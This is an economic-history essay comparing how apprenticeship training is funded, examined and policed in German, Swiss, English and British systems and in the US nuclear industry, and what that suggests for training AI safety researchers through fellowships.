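German apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an outside examination, so most of what they learn is useful to other firms. Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB, 2026) surveyed more than 3,000 firms that trained apprentices in 2022/23. On average, an apprentice cost a firm €26,210 a year, including pay, and did work worth most of that, leaving a net cost of €8,086 a year.

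Swiss firms make money on the average apprentice. Gehret, Kuhn and Schweri (2025), in *Lohnt sich die Ausbildung von Lernenden?*, surveyed about 6,700 Swiss training firms for the same year and converted the German figures into francs.

| Per apprentice per year, in Swiss francs | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training, including the apprentice's pay | 26,085 | 27,984 |
| Value of the apprentice's work, plus any grants | 18,037 | 32,526 |
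| Net result for the firm | −8,047 | +4,542 |

German firms hope to recover their training costs by keeping apprentices on. About 62 per cent of apprentices are still with the firm a year after they finish, and 36 per cent after five years. At firms with 500 or more employees, the figures are 82 and 56 per cent. Each apprentice who stays saves the firm from hiring someone else, which costs €13,689 on average but less than €5,700 at half of firms. At 62 per cent retention, the average saving is about €8,500 per apprentice, compared with a net cost of roughly €23,000 for a three-year apprenticeship. Firms can recover the rest only through other benefits, such as shorter vacancies or former apprentices who produce more than they are paid, and some firms may lose money.

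The true cost may also be lower, because the survey values apprentices' skilled work at skilled workers' wages. If skilled workers produce more than they earn, as Acemoglu and Pischke believe, apprentices' work is worth more too. They recalculated the cost with German figures for 1991, assuming that skilled workers produced twice what they earned and leaving out the cost of part-time trainers. Under these assumptions, the average firm made money on its apprentices, but firms with at least 500 employees still lost about 7,600 marks a year on each one. So the evidence that firms pay for general training is strongest for large employers.

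Swiss workers change employers more often than German ones, so Swiss firms try to recover their training costs before the apprenticeship ends. Their apprentices spend less time on exercises and more on productive work. Gehret and colleagues cite research showing that German firms moved in the same direction after Germany loosened its labour laws from 2003. Swiss firms' returns vary by occupation. According to a summary by Gehret and colleagues, they earn a large surplus on apprentice electricians, roughly break even on IT apprentices and lose money on precision machinists.

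High turnover therefore doesn't have to prevent training, as long as beginners do useful work early on. An AI safety fellow who builds a test that the company uses has repaid some of the cost of training, whereas one who spends four months on an experiment that fails has repaid none of it, though they may have learned just as much.

### Which safety skills can move

Most skills that safety practitioners need are general. Someone who can design an evaluation, judge which research questions are worth pursuing or explain a model's risks to a legislator can do so for many employers. But knowledge of one company's code, internal tools and the people who must approve a release is mostly useful only at that company.

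Some skills fall between these, because people can learn them only at a large AI company but can then use them at any other. The ability to navigate a large production codebase, for instance, would transfer easily from OpenAI to Anthropic, as would experience of making a model safer without making it worse at other tasks. Acemoglu and Pischke make the same point about printers, whose skills are of little use outside printing but are general because there are many printing firms. There are far fewer leading AI companies, which might weaken competition for these workers, but few people have the skills and the companies are rich.

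A company that opened its codebase to fellows would therefore risk its secrets to train people its closest rivals would like to hire. Under Becker's theory, the company should be more willing to train its own new employees this way, since they already have some reason to stay.

### Who pays for the fellowships

Philanthropists pay for much of the training outside the companies. MATS Research has thanked the grant-makers Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, saying it could not run its upcoming programmes without their donations. These funders do not face the problem Becker described, because they want people to work on AI safety and don't much mind who employs them. They do not lose out when a fellow leaves for another safety organisation.

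For its ten-week autumn 2026 round, MATS Research offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow if they spend the whole computing budget. MATS also provided office space, housing and meals, and had to pay its own staff. If a mentor costs an employer $250 an hour and spends two hours a week with a fellow, that adds $5,000. Some of the mentors work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those companies contribute to the training if their staff mentor during working hours.

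Fellows pay by giving up wages. A software engineer who earns $15,000 a month gives up $10,000 a month to join MATS, or about $23,000 over ten weeks, less the value of the housing and meals. A doctoral student on $3,500 a month gains money. The fellowship is therefore much more expensive for experienced people, who could probably supervise others sooner.

The companies pay for their own fellowships. OpenAI provides a monthly stipend, mentoring and computing support for nearly five months. Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for 2026, more than three times what MATS pays, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, the stipend and computing come to roughly $125,000 per fellow. Both companies are paying mainly for general skills, which Becker would not have expected.

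### Movement between employers

Safety staff move between rivals. Andrea Vallone founded a research team at OpenAI and led its work on how models should respond to emotionally dependent users, then joined Anthropic in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly accused it of putting new products ahead of safety. In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic.

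Well-known departures are a poor guide to how many people leave. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. With the invented costs and wages in the example above, training would pay for itself at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI. But SignalFire's figures cover employees in general, and safety staff may leave for different reasons. If Leike's complaint is typical, a company that neglects safety will find it harder to keep the people it trains, and higher pay may not solve the problem.

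California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all non-compete clauses since 1872. An employee there can leave and join a rival immediately, although she may not take trade secrets with her. Britain enforces such clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay.

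Non-compete clauses may encourage training. A 2019 study of American states by the economist Evan Starr found that workers in the occupations most affected received about 14 per cent more training in states with average enforcement of the clauses than in states with no enforcement. Their wages were about 4 per cent lower. But California's AI companies probably also benefit from the state's ban on non-compete clauses, because they can hire people others have trained.

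Pay gaps draw people away from government and nonprofits. In 2025 Anthropic advertised safety research posts in San Francisco at about $315,000 to $560,000 a year, plus shares. The main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, and the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Nonprofits' salaries vary, but they have no shares to offer. A government institute that trains evaluators well may therefore have many applicants but few experienced staff, like the military in Becker's example.

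When a trained evaluator moves from one AI company to another, the first company loses money but the public may lose nothing, because she still does safety work. If she moves from a government institute to a company, the public loses some of its ability to check that company.

### Why an AI company might still pay

Recruitment is probably the main reason to fund a fellowship. Becker counted money spent on learning about an employee's ability as a specific investment if other firms can't get that information. After four months with a fellow, Anthropic knows much more about her than a rival that has only read her paper. A fellowship can also improve the pool of applicants. Bhaskar and Holden (2003) argue in *Wage Differentiation via Subsidised General Training* that firms that can't adjust each person's wage to her ability will pay for general training to attract better workers, and may even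 provide too much of it.

If 35 per cent of fellows join Anthropic, as its past record suggests, the fellowship costs about $360,000 per recruit at 2026 rates. That would be expensive for recruitment alone, but the company also gets four months of research from every fellow. A company that funds training for these benefits has little reason to train future auditors, civil servants or employees of the outside firms that build its tests.

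Paying for research also gives a company some influence over what people study. OpenAI's priorities for fellows include important subjects such as safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. But a company is unlikely to pay people to learn how to prove that it has broken its own safety commitments, or how a regulator could force it to withdraw a model. Fellows often continue with the subject they started on, so these gaps could last for years.

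Some companies may train people for the sake of their reputation. The Swiss firms in the survey agreed most strongly that training apprentices is a shared task of the business community, and Gehret and colleagues also mention that training improves a firm's image with customers and potential recruits. An AI company that wants the trust of investors and regulators might reason similarly. But outsiders can count fellows and papers much more easily than they can judge mentoring. A company that trains for reputation will be tempted to offer many places with little supervision, and to neglect confidential work that outsiders would not notice, such as checking test environments.

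Finally, an accident at one company could hurt the others, because customers might lose trust in AI and governments might restrict all of them. Suppose a $10 million course for the people who test models would reduce the expected losses of five companies by $4 million each. The course would save them $20 million in total, but none would pay for it alone. A compulsory levy could make all five contribute. If one company were large enough to bear 60 per cent of the losses, it would save $12 million and might pay for the whole course itself. Even then, it would have no financial reason to train people to prevent harm that falls only on the public.

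## How guilds, Germany and Britain shared responsibility for training

For centuries, employers have tried to hire workers trained by others instead of training their own, and towns and governments have tried several ways to stop them. In most European towns, guilds, the associations of craftsmen or merchants that controlled a trade, made rules for masters and apprentices. Germany later gave legal powers over training to chambers that employers must join, and Britain has twice made employers pay a training levy. Each system had to settle who would pay for training, who would teach and examine the trainees, and who would punish masters who taught badly or employers who poached trained workers.

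### Apprenticeship under the English guilds

England was the only country in premodern Europe with a national law on apprenticeship, according to Prak and Wallis. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 set a minimum term of seven years, required apprentices to be at least 24 when they finished, and reserved most trades outside farming for people who had completed an apprenticeship.

*Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* (Wallis, 2007) describes the usual terms of an apprenticeship. Parents often paid the master a fee, called a premium, and the master provided food, lodging and instruction. Masters rarely paid apprentices wages, and in 1527 London banned its citizens from paying them. Premiums varied with the trade and the master's reputation. The writer Daniel Defoe thought that a premium excused an apprentice from menial chores, so richer families may have been buying faster teaching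 as well as a place.

Masters taught their apprentices, but in England usually nobody examined the apprentices. Some guilds expected a certain level of skill, but apprentices qualified mainly by finishing their term. They could then become freemen of the town, with the right to trade there. Guilds and town courts heard apprentices' complaints about beatings, bad food and a lack of teaching, and masters' complaints about theft, drunkenness and running away. They could cancel the contract, though guilds probably tended to favour the masters who belonged to them. Guilds also banned poaching, but their rules applied only within the town.

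Judges applied the Statute only to trades that had existed in 1563. Adam Smith mocked the results in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A coach-maker could not make his own wheels unless he had served an apprenticeship as a wheelwright, but a wheelwright could make coaches because nobody in England had made them in 1563. Many of the new industries of Manchester and Birmingham escaped the rules for the same reason. Parliament repealed the apprenticeship clauses in 1814, over the protests of many skilled workers, and left masters and families to agree their own terms.

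### Whether guilds taught or excluded

Economic historians disagree about what guilds were for. S. R. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that they emerged to provide transferable skills. On this account, a master loses money on an apprentice in the early years and recovers it later, when the apprentice is skilled but still works for his keep. If the apprentice leaves halfway, the master doesn't recover his loss. Few masters would teach without some way to make apprentices stay, which a guild could provide by keeping runaways out of the trade. It could also act against a master who took an apprentice's fee and taught him nothing. Epstein thought guilds also helped technology spread, because skilled workers carried methods from town to town.

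Sheilagh Ogilvie points out in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014) that for 300 to 600 years, people in most European towns needed a guild's licence to practise a craft or trade. In a later book, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), she accepts that guilds brought the public some benefits. But she argues that they mainly enriched their members at the expense of customers and outsiders, then shared the profits with the rulers who enforced their privileges.

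Some of her evidence concerns training. A review of the book by AIER, an American free-market institute, mentions that chimney sweeps had to serve terms far too long for the work, and that many guilds sold the title of master to people who had neither passed an exam nor completed an apprenticeship. Customers could therefore learn little about a master's skill from the title.

The length of apprenticeships also fits her view better. Wallis notes that terms varied little between crafts with similar political influence in the same region, but a good deal between regions. If guilds had set terms by what apprentices needed to learn, difficult crafts would have had much longer terms than easy ones. In early nineteenth-century Paris, after France had abolished its guilds, apprenticeships in a single trade lasted from six months to six years.

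In a newer argument, guilds were useful but not essential. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) models an economy in which skill passes from person to person. If young people learn only from relatives, a good method tends to stay in the family. European apprentices often learned from strangers, so good methods spread further, and the paper presents this as part of the reason Europe pulled ahead of other regions. That may be right, but guilds could have been better than clans at spreading skill and still worse than a system with no limits on entry.

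### Apprentices who left early

Epstein's argument depends on guilds being able to hold apprentices to their contracts. Wallis tested this by matching guild records with a 1695 London tax assessment that listed the members of each household. Only 98 of the 166 apprentices who should have been living with their masters were there. About a quarter of the first-year apprentices were missing, as were 8 of the 13 in their seventh year.

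These figures overstate how many had quit. Some apprentices were away on their master's business, the tax assessors probably missed a few, and about a tenth of all apprentices had moved to another master. Minns and Wallis (2012) used larger samples from London and Bristol in *Rules and reality* and found that some absent apprentices came back shortly before their terms ended. But in the guilds that Wallis checked, only a quarter of the missing apprentices ever became freemen, so many of them had evidently left for good. One shoemaker's apprentice left after three years because he thought he understood the business "pretty well".

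Masters kept taking apprentices anyway, and Wallis thinks this was because they had little to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that an apprentice costs £10 a year to keep and teach properly, and that his work is worth £4 in the first year and £3 more each year after that. The master is £9 down after three years, breaks even at the end of the fifth, and is £21 ahead if the apprentice stays for all seven. If half his apprentices leave by the third year, the master will probably stop taking them.

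A master can avoid this risk by teaching less. Suppose he spends only £6 a year on the apprentice and has him sweep, carry and mind the shop, leaving him to pick up the craft by watching. The apprentice's work is worth £7 a year for the first two years, £8 for the next two, £9 for the two after that and £10 in the last. The master gains only £16 over seven years, but he makes a profit every year, so he loses nothing whenever the apprentice leaves. The apprentice ends up much less skilled than he could have been.

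Wage records support the idea that beginners were useful. London's official wage rates for 1589 allowed a master tiler 11 pence a day for an apprentice's work, when a basic diet cost about two and a half pence. The apprentices were mostly strong teenagers who had already worked at home.

Apprenticeship therefore didn't need guilds to enforce its contracts, which counts heavily against Epstein's explanation. Guilds may still have enforced contracts better in other places, and in eighteenth-century Antwerp almost all apprentice tinsmiths and plumbers finished their terms. In London, about 60 per cent of printers' apprentices became freemen, compared with 45 per cent of apprentices in general. The law allowed printing in only two other English towns, Oxford and Cambridge. Apprentices with fewer places to go were more likely to stay, as Becker's theory of training would suggest.

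### Germany's craft chambers

Germany removed its restrictions on apprenticeship in 1869, letting anyone open a workshop and take apprentices. In *Institutions and Social Change*, Thelen (2003) thinks the country was then heading the same way as Britain, where employers increasingly used apprentices as cheap labour and taught them little. Germans called this practice *Lehrlingszüchterei*, roughly "apprentice breeding".

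The German government first tried to solve the problem by giving voluntary guilds more authority. This did not work well, because a master could stay outside the guild and still hire the people its members had trained. A law of 1897 therefore set up craft chambers that every craft business had to join. The chambers could set the length of training, limit how many apprentices a workshop took, and stop masters who taught badly from taking more apprentices. They also controlled the examinations, and for decades workers could be certified as skilled only through the chambers.

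According to Thelen, the imperial government wanted the law more to win small masters as allies against a growing socialist movement than to improve training. The Social Democrats opposed it. Other historians give more weight to economic motives. Whatever the motive, the law reduced the exploitation of apprentices. It also gave parents a reason to accept low pay for their children, because they would leave with a certificate that employers recognised.

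### The engineering firms' campaign for a certificate

Large engineering firms such as M.A.N., Siemens and Borsig set up their own training workshops from the 1890s because the crafts did not supply enough skilled workers, or good enough ones. They combined training with company housing and sickness insurance. The head of M.A.N. said that training in-house tied workers to the firm "so that the workers did not want to leave".

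However, their apprentices received no certificate at the end. A young person trained in a craft workshop could move into a factory, take certain public jobs, or become a master and train others. One trained at M.A.N. could work in a factory but had few of the other options, even though M.A.N. probably taught better. Many parents preferred the workshop. Some firms arranged for the local craft chamber to examine their apprentices, but factory apprentices failed more often than craft apprentices, and the firms and chambers quarrelled over who should sit on the examination boards and what the exams should test.

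The firms wanted the chambers of industry and commerce to have the same powers as the craft chambers. In 1908 two engineering associations founded a committee on technical education, known as DATSCH, to campaign for this. But heavy industry, which relied on semi-skilled labour, had little interest, and the national association of the chambers of industry and commerce would not support the idea before the First World War.

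DATSCH made more progress in the 1920s by working out what a certificate would cover. It listed the skilled trades in metalworking, described the skills each required, and wrote courses for the most common trades. Most engineering firms apparently used this material, although nobody could compel them to. The engineering employers' association by then included 90 per cent of machine builders. Many of these firms were too small to design their own courses, and smaller firms gained most from a common standard.

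The metalworkers' union helped to enforce standards too. It wanted its members to have skills they could take to other employers, and it negotiated over pay, the length of apprenticeships and the number of apprentices. The share of its agreements that included rules on apprenticeship rose from under 3 per cent in 1920 to about 46 per cent by 1930.

The craft chambers fought industrial training because small workshops depended on apprentices for cheap labour and feared losing them to factories that offered better pay and teaching. Local chambers refused to recognise the results of industrial tests or to let industrial apprentices sit the master's examination. The chambers had improved craft training, but for almost 40 years they also used their control of the certificate to obstruct industrial training, which was often better.

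### How the system became national

The Nazi government, which had already destroyed the unions, broke the deadlock because it wanted large numbers of interchangeable skilled workers for arms production. From 1935 it gave the chambers of industry and commerce the power to certify, made DATSCH's standards binding, and required metal and construction firms with ten or more workers to train apprentices. In 1937 it made a final examination compulsory for every apprentice. The number taking the industrial examination rose from just under 24,000 that year to over 110,000 in 1939.

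The compulsory examination also exposed employers who trained badly, because the chambers collected every result and could see whose apprentices kept failing. Previously, only the keenest apprentices had sat a test, so a firm could hide the others.

Even heavy industry, which had wanted to train workers for its own plants in its own way, came to support the chambers. The German Labour Front, a Nazi Party organisation, was trying to take over training and examinations, and the companies preferred a system run by other employers to one run by the party.

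After the war, the chambers resumed their work with little interruption. The unions returned and asked for an equal say in running the system, as they had first done in 1919. They did not ask to abolish it, because many of their members and officials had qualified through it. The Vocational Training Act of 1969 put crafts and industry under one national law and gave unions more say in deciding what each occupation involved.

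### The dual system now

Germans call the system "dual" because apprentices learn in two places, usually spending three or four days a week at a firm and the rest at a public vocational school. The firm pays the apprentice's wage and funds the workplace training, and the state funds the school. Employers and unions negotiate the training content for each of more than 300 recognised occupations, and the federal government issues it as a binding regulation.

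The chambers decide which firms are fit to train, register each apprenticeship contract and organise the examinations. Each examination board has equal numbers of employer and employee representatives and at least one vocational teacher, so an employer cannot decide alone whether its apprentice passes. The authorities can bar a firm that trains badly from taking apprentices.

Nobody in Germany punishes firms for poaching workers whom other firms have trained. Industry-wide pay agreements discourage poaching, because a rival on the same pay scale has less to offer, but these agreements now cover only about half of German employees. Firms that train apprentices accept that many will eventually leave.

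Employers still have more power than unions. Unions sit on the chambers' training committees, but policy changes that affect finances go to the full assembly, where unions have no seats. The two sides have nevertheless cooperated well on the content of training. In 1984 they agreed to revise the metalworking occupations completely, even though the industry was in the middle of its biggest strike since the war.

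### Why British firms did not train collectively

Britain also had skilled unions and engineering firms, but they fought over apprenticeship. Thelen attributes the difference to the order of events. When German unions began to grow, the craft chambers already controlled who counted as skilled, so unions could not raise wages by restricting entry to a trade. They could only try to make the existing qualification more valuable, which gave them the same interest in good training as the engineering firms.

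Britain had no such body, and unions of skilled workers tried to limit the number of apprentices themselves. According to the summary of Thelen's later research in *Beyond Comparative Institutional Analysis*, employers took on large numbers of young people as cheap labour, and the engineering unions resisted. Any proposal to change training then became part of a dispute over wages and control of the workplace. Employers who wanted more apprentices might be seeking cheaper workers, and unions might call for higher standards to limit competition for jobs.

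Wages widened the gap in training between Germany and Britain. Just after the First World War, industry-wide bargaining in Germany raised unskilled pay relative to skilled pay, so employers had more reason to train unskilled workers, for the reasons Acemoglu and Pischke later set out. In Britain, craft unions restored much of the earlier difference between skilled and unskilled pay.

Poaching also mattered more to some German firms than to others. M.A.N. dominated its local labour market and lost few of the people it trained. Berlin had many engineering firms close together, and in 1919 its metal employers tried to agree on maximum wages to stop bidding against one another for workers. The attempt failed, but firms in such places became more willing to negotiate common rules with the unions. Safety researchers in San Francisco, much like Berlin's machinists, can change employers without moving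 house.

Thelen's explanation is persuasive because it accounts for what the unions and firms asked for. But it rests on a few countries that differed in many other ways, and much of the German training system came from a dictatorship preparing for war. No government could copy that sequence of events. The parts worth borrowing are the examination and the balance of interests on the boards.

### Britain's training boards

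For most of the twentieth century, British governments left training to employers. By the early 1960s they worried that firms were training too few people and poaching the rest from each other. The Industrial Training Act of 1964 let the government create a board for each industry, with equal numbers of employers and trade unionists, and some educationists. The boards charged firms a levy and used it to pay grants for training that met their standards.

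The engineering board's levy began at 2.5 per cent of payroll, so a firm with a payroll of £1 million paid £25,000. A firm that trained nobody lost this money to firms that trained, while one that trained more than its share could receive more than it had paid. This dealt with poaching fairly directly, because firms that relied on workers trained elsewhere had to help pay for the training.

Many employers disliked the boards. Small firms complained about paperwork and suspected that large ones, which had training departments to fill in the forms, were getting most of the grants. Boards could pay for training that firms would have done anyway. Each board covered one industry, but typists and computer programmers could work in any industry. The Act did not require apprentices to pass a final examination, so many still qualified by completing the required years.

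In 1973 Parliament limited most levies to 1 per cent of payroll and exempted firms that trained enough people for their own needs. The exemption defeated much of the levy's purpose, because when workers move between firms, an industry needs some firms to train more people than they keep. The number of apprentices in British manufacturing fell from about 240,000 in the mid-1960s to about 150,000 in 1980. Manufacturing was also losing jobs, so these figures cannot show whether the boards slowed the decline or had no effect on it.

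In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government decided to abolish 16 of the 23 boards and rely mainly on voluntary arrangements. Manufacturing apprenticeships then fell much further, during a deep recession. The boards for construction and engineering construction survived and still charge a levy. Workers in these industries move constantly between sites and employers, so most firms can see that they will hire people whom other firms have trained.

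### The apprenticeship levy of 2017

In April 2017 the government again required employers to pay towards training. Employers across the United Kingdom now pay 0.5 per cent of their pay bill, less an allowance of £15,000, so only those with a pay bill above £3 million owe anything. An employer with a pay bill of £10 million pays £35,000 a year. The share for an employer's English workforce went into an account, the government added 10 per cent, and the employer had two years to spend the money on apprenticeships. For smaller employers, the government paid 90 per cent of training costs at first and 95 per cent from 2019.

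Under the 1964 levy, boards moved money from firms that did not train to firms that did. Under the 2017 levy, by contrast, each large employer gets first use of its own money, and whatever it doesn't spend does not automatically go to its competitors. *Growth and Skills Levy: Apprentices* (Western, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, makes clear that the apprenticeships budget is not the same as the levy's income. The Treasury sets the budget separately.

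The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from 509,000 in 2015/16 to 393,000 in 2018/19, according to the consultancy London Economics. The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) calls the apprenticeship levy a failure, citing a 31 per cent fall in starts and a £9.5 billion real-terms fall in employers' spending on training in England since the levy began. But before-and-after comparisons can't separate the levy's effect from that of everything else that changed. The government had also set a 12-month minimum length, required apprentices to spend at least a fifth of their time training away from the job, and introduced new standards with an outside assessment at the end. Some short, cheap courses that had counted as apprenticeships disappeared.

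*The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021) makes a better comparison, between employers that paid the levy and similar ones that did not. The levy payers cut their lower-level apprenticeships by less and increased their higher-level ones by more. Among those with pay bills just above the levy threshold, the difference was between 0.1 and 0.5 apprentices per 100 employees. These employers started with about one intermediate or advanced apprentice per 100 employees, so the effect was not trivial. The levy payers did not appear to cut other recorded training to make room for apprenticeships.

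The true effect on the country was probably smaller. Some employers that didn't pay the levy seem to have struggled to get apprenticeships funded after 2017. If the reform caused this, comparing levy payers with them overstates the levy's benefit.

The levy may have changed who received training more than it changed the amount of training. Dickinson and Hogarth found that levy payers preferred to train existing staff at higher levels, sometimes by converting courses they already ran into apprenticeships. Before 2017, about 4 per cent of new apprenticeships were at the higher levels, which start just above school-leaving qualifications and run up to master's degrees. By 2018/19 the share was 19 per cent. In 2024/25, almost 40 per cent of the 353,500 new apprenticeships were at these levels, according to the Department for Education's *Apprenticeships* (2026). Over half of that year's new apprentices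 were 25 or older, and about 44 per cent had already worked for their employer for more than a year. Starts by young people fell by 40 per cent in ten years, according to Skills England (2026), the government's skills agency.

A manager who takes a degree at the company's expense may learn a lot, but this does little to help someone enter an occupation. A levy on AI companies would have the same weakness if each company could spend the money on courses for its own engineers.

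### What replaced it

Britain now calls the charge the Growth and Skills Levy. It still falls on employers with pay bills above £3 million, according to HR Grapevine's *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), but ministers have tried to steer the money towards young people. In January 2026 the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21. Employers rushed to beat the deadline, and starts at that level rose by 41 per cent in 2024/25.

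A government factsheet, also called *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), lists further changes for England from August. The 10 per cent addition has gone, and employers have 12 months to spend new money instead of 24. An employer whose account is empty must pay 25 per cent of the cost of training a new apprentice aged 25 or over, up from 5 per cent. For a £20,000 course, its share rises from £1,000 to £5,000. Training for new apprentices under 25 is free to the employer.

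Employers can also spend the levy on short courses of 30 to 140 hours for existing staff. One covers how to adopt, buy and govern AI systems. A hospital manager could learn enough from it to ask an auditor sensible questions, but 140 hours is not enough to train an auditor. It is too early to measure the effects of these changes.

### Which of the conditions AI safety has

Private responsibility for training has worked best where every employer had to belong to the body in charge, someone other than the employer examined the trainees, a group with different interests shared control, and the occupation stayed much the same for years. AI safety has very little compulsory membership or occupational stability, and only partial forms of independent examination and shared control.

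No AI company has to join a body that oversees training. The standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 is voluntary, like the German guilds before 1897, and a company that stays out can still hire people trained by the group's members. A government could make membership compulsory, but the example of the craft chambers suggests that members may misuse the power this gives them. A chamber run by the largest AI companies might set an examination that suits their own staff and refuse to recognise evaluators trained at a university or a nonprofit.

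ISACA and the IAPP act as outside examiners for auditors and governance staff, but nobody does the same for people who evaluate the most capable models. The mentor who taught a fellow usually makes the final judgement on them. Outside examination may be the easiest condition to improve, because several fellowships could agree to have one another's mentors assess a piece of each fellow's work. If one programme's fellows kept doing badly, the others would find out, much as the German chambers did.

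Few groups inside AI companies can counter the employer's influence over training. Safety staff can threaten to leave, which gives them some individual power over pay but does little for beginners. Unions are rare, although in 2025 about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were reportedly trying to join one, mainly because they objected to military contracts. Outside the companies, METR, government institutes and the philanthropists who fund fellowships all have reasons to want good training and portable skills, but none of them has a vote on how a company trains its staff. In Germany, by contrast, unions help write the training rules. Britain's assurance consortium has no union among its founding members.

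AI safety would also need unions to negotiate wage agreements like those that reduced poaching in Germany. Employers who make such deals among themselves risk breaking competition law. Apple, Google and two other technology companies agreed in 2015 to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees who accused them of agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

The lack of a stable occupation is the hardest problem to fix. Germany created its modern IT apprenticeships in 1997 and did not fully overhaul them until 2020. That would be far too slow for model evaluation, where one practitioner reports that AI agents have already required mostly new methods. Thelen also notes that researchers credit the looser British and American systems with producing more of the high-end skills that IT requires. But governance and the auditing of ordinary business software change more slowly and employ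 far more people. A German-style system of agreed content and outside examiners could plausibly start there, with rules that its members can revise every year.

### The four questions compared

| System | Who paid? | Who taught? | Who examined? | Who punished bad training or poaching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English guild apprenticeship, 1563–1814 | Parents through fees, apprentices through unpaid work | The master and his workers | Usually nobody; apprentices served a fixed term | Guilds and town courts, but only locally |
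| German crafts from 1897 | Masters, who recovered much of the cost from apprentices' work | Masters | Craft chambers | Chambers could stop a master from training; nobody punished poaching |
| German dual system now | Firms, apprentices through low pay, and the state for schools | Firms and vocational schools | Boards of employers, employees and teachers | The authorities can bar a firm from training; pay agreements discourage poaching |
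| Britain before 1964 | Employers, and apprentices through low pay | Skilled workers, with some college classes | Usually nobody, apart from optional college exams | Nobody consistently |
| British training boards, 1964 to the 1980s | All but the smallest firms in an industry, through the levy | Firms and colleges | No compulsory final exam | Boards refused grants for bad training; poachers still paid the levy |
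| British levy since 2017 | Large employers and the state | Employers and approved training providers | Usually an outside assessor | The government can stop funding a provider; nobody punishes poaching |
| AI safety fellowships | Philanthropists, AI companies, and fellows who give up higher pay | Mentors and research managers | Mostly the mentor | Nobody |

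## How the US nuclear industry took charge of its own training

Between 1979 and 1985, the utilities that run America's nuclear power stations set up a body that inspected their plants, graded them and accredited their training programmes. They organised much faster than German craftsmen and manufacturers, who took joint responsibility for training only after the law made them join a chamber. Their scheme is the strongest precedent for letting AI companies oversee the training of their own safety staff, but the utilities acted after a frightening accident and under a regulator that could close them down.

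### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from a reactor. One instrument seemed to show too much water, and the operators had been trained to worry about overfilling. They cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the pumps, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the manufacturer warned that operators needed new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

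The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, put little of the blame on the operators. The commission called the system that trained them "shallow" and "deficient", according to Time's *Energy*. An industry spokesman admitted to Time that utilities had taught people to run plants as if nothing ever went wrong. The commission recommended accredited training institutions for operators and their supervisors. It also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, besides obeying stricter government rules.

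### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, largely out of self-interest, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of around $100 million, and each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned.

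INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the site, where they also watched crews deal with simulated emergencies. INPO passed useful lessons to the other plants without naming the plant they came from. The inspections also trained the borrowed inspectors, who could take what they had seen back to their own utilities.

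INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of sites earned a 1 and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4, so roughly seven to ten sites were clearly behind the rest.

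Plants with good grades also pay lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities jointly own. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 no utility had ever left INPO. This requirement made membership very hard to refuse, as German law did for the craft chambers.

INPO is rich enough to match the industry's salaries, which helps it avoid the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. In 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, and its board still consisted of utility chief executives, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

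### The academy and its accrediting board

The accrediting board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) held its first formal meeting in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at the Oconee power station in South Carolina. The National Academy for Nuclear Training followed in September 1985. *Training and Qualification*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that INPO accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites within five months. The academy offers some courses, mainly for managers, but utilities train most of their own staff. The board decides whether to accredit each programme.

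Today the board has 16 to 24 members from the nuclear industry, universities and training departments in other industries, along with some NRC nominees. Five members sit on each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. They decide every six years whether to renew each programme's accreditation, and they can put a weak programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

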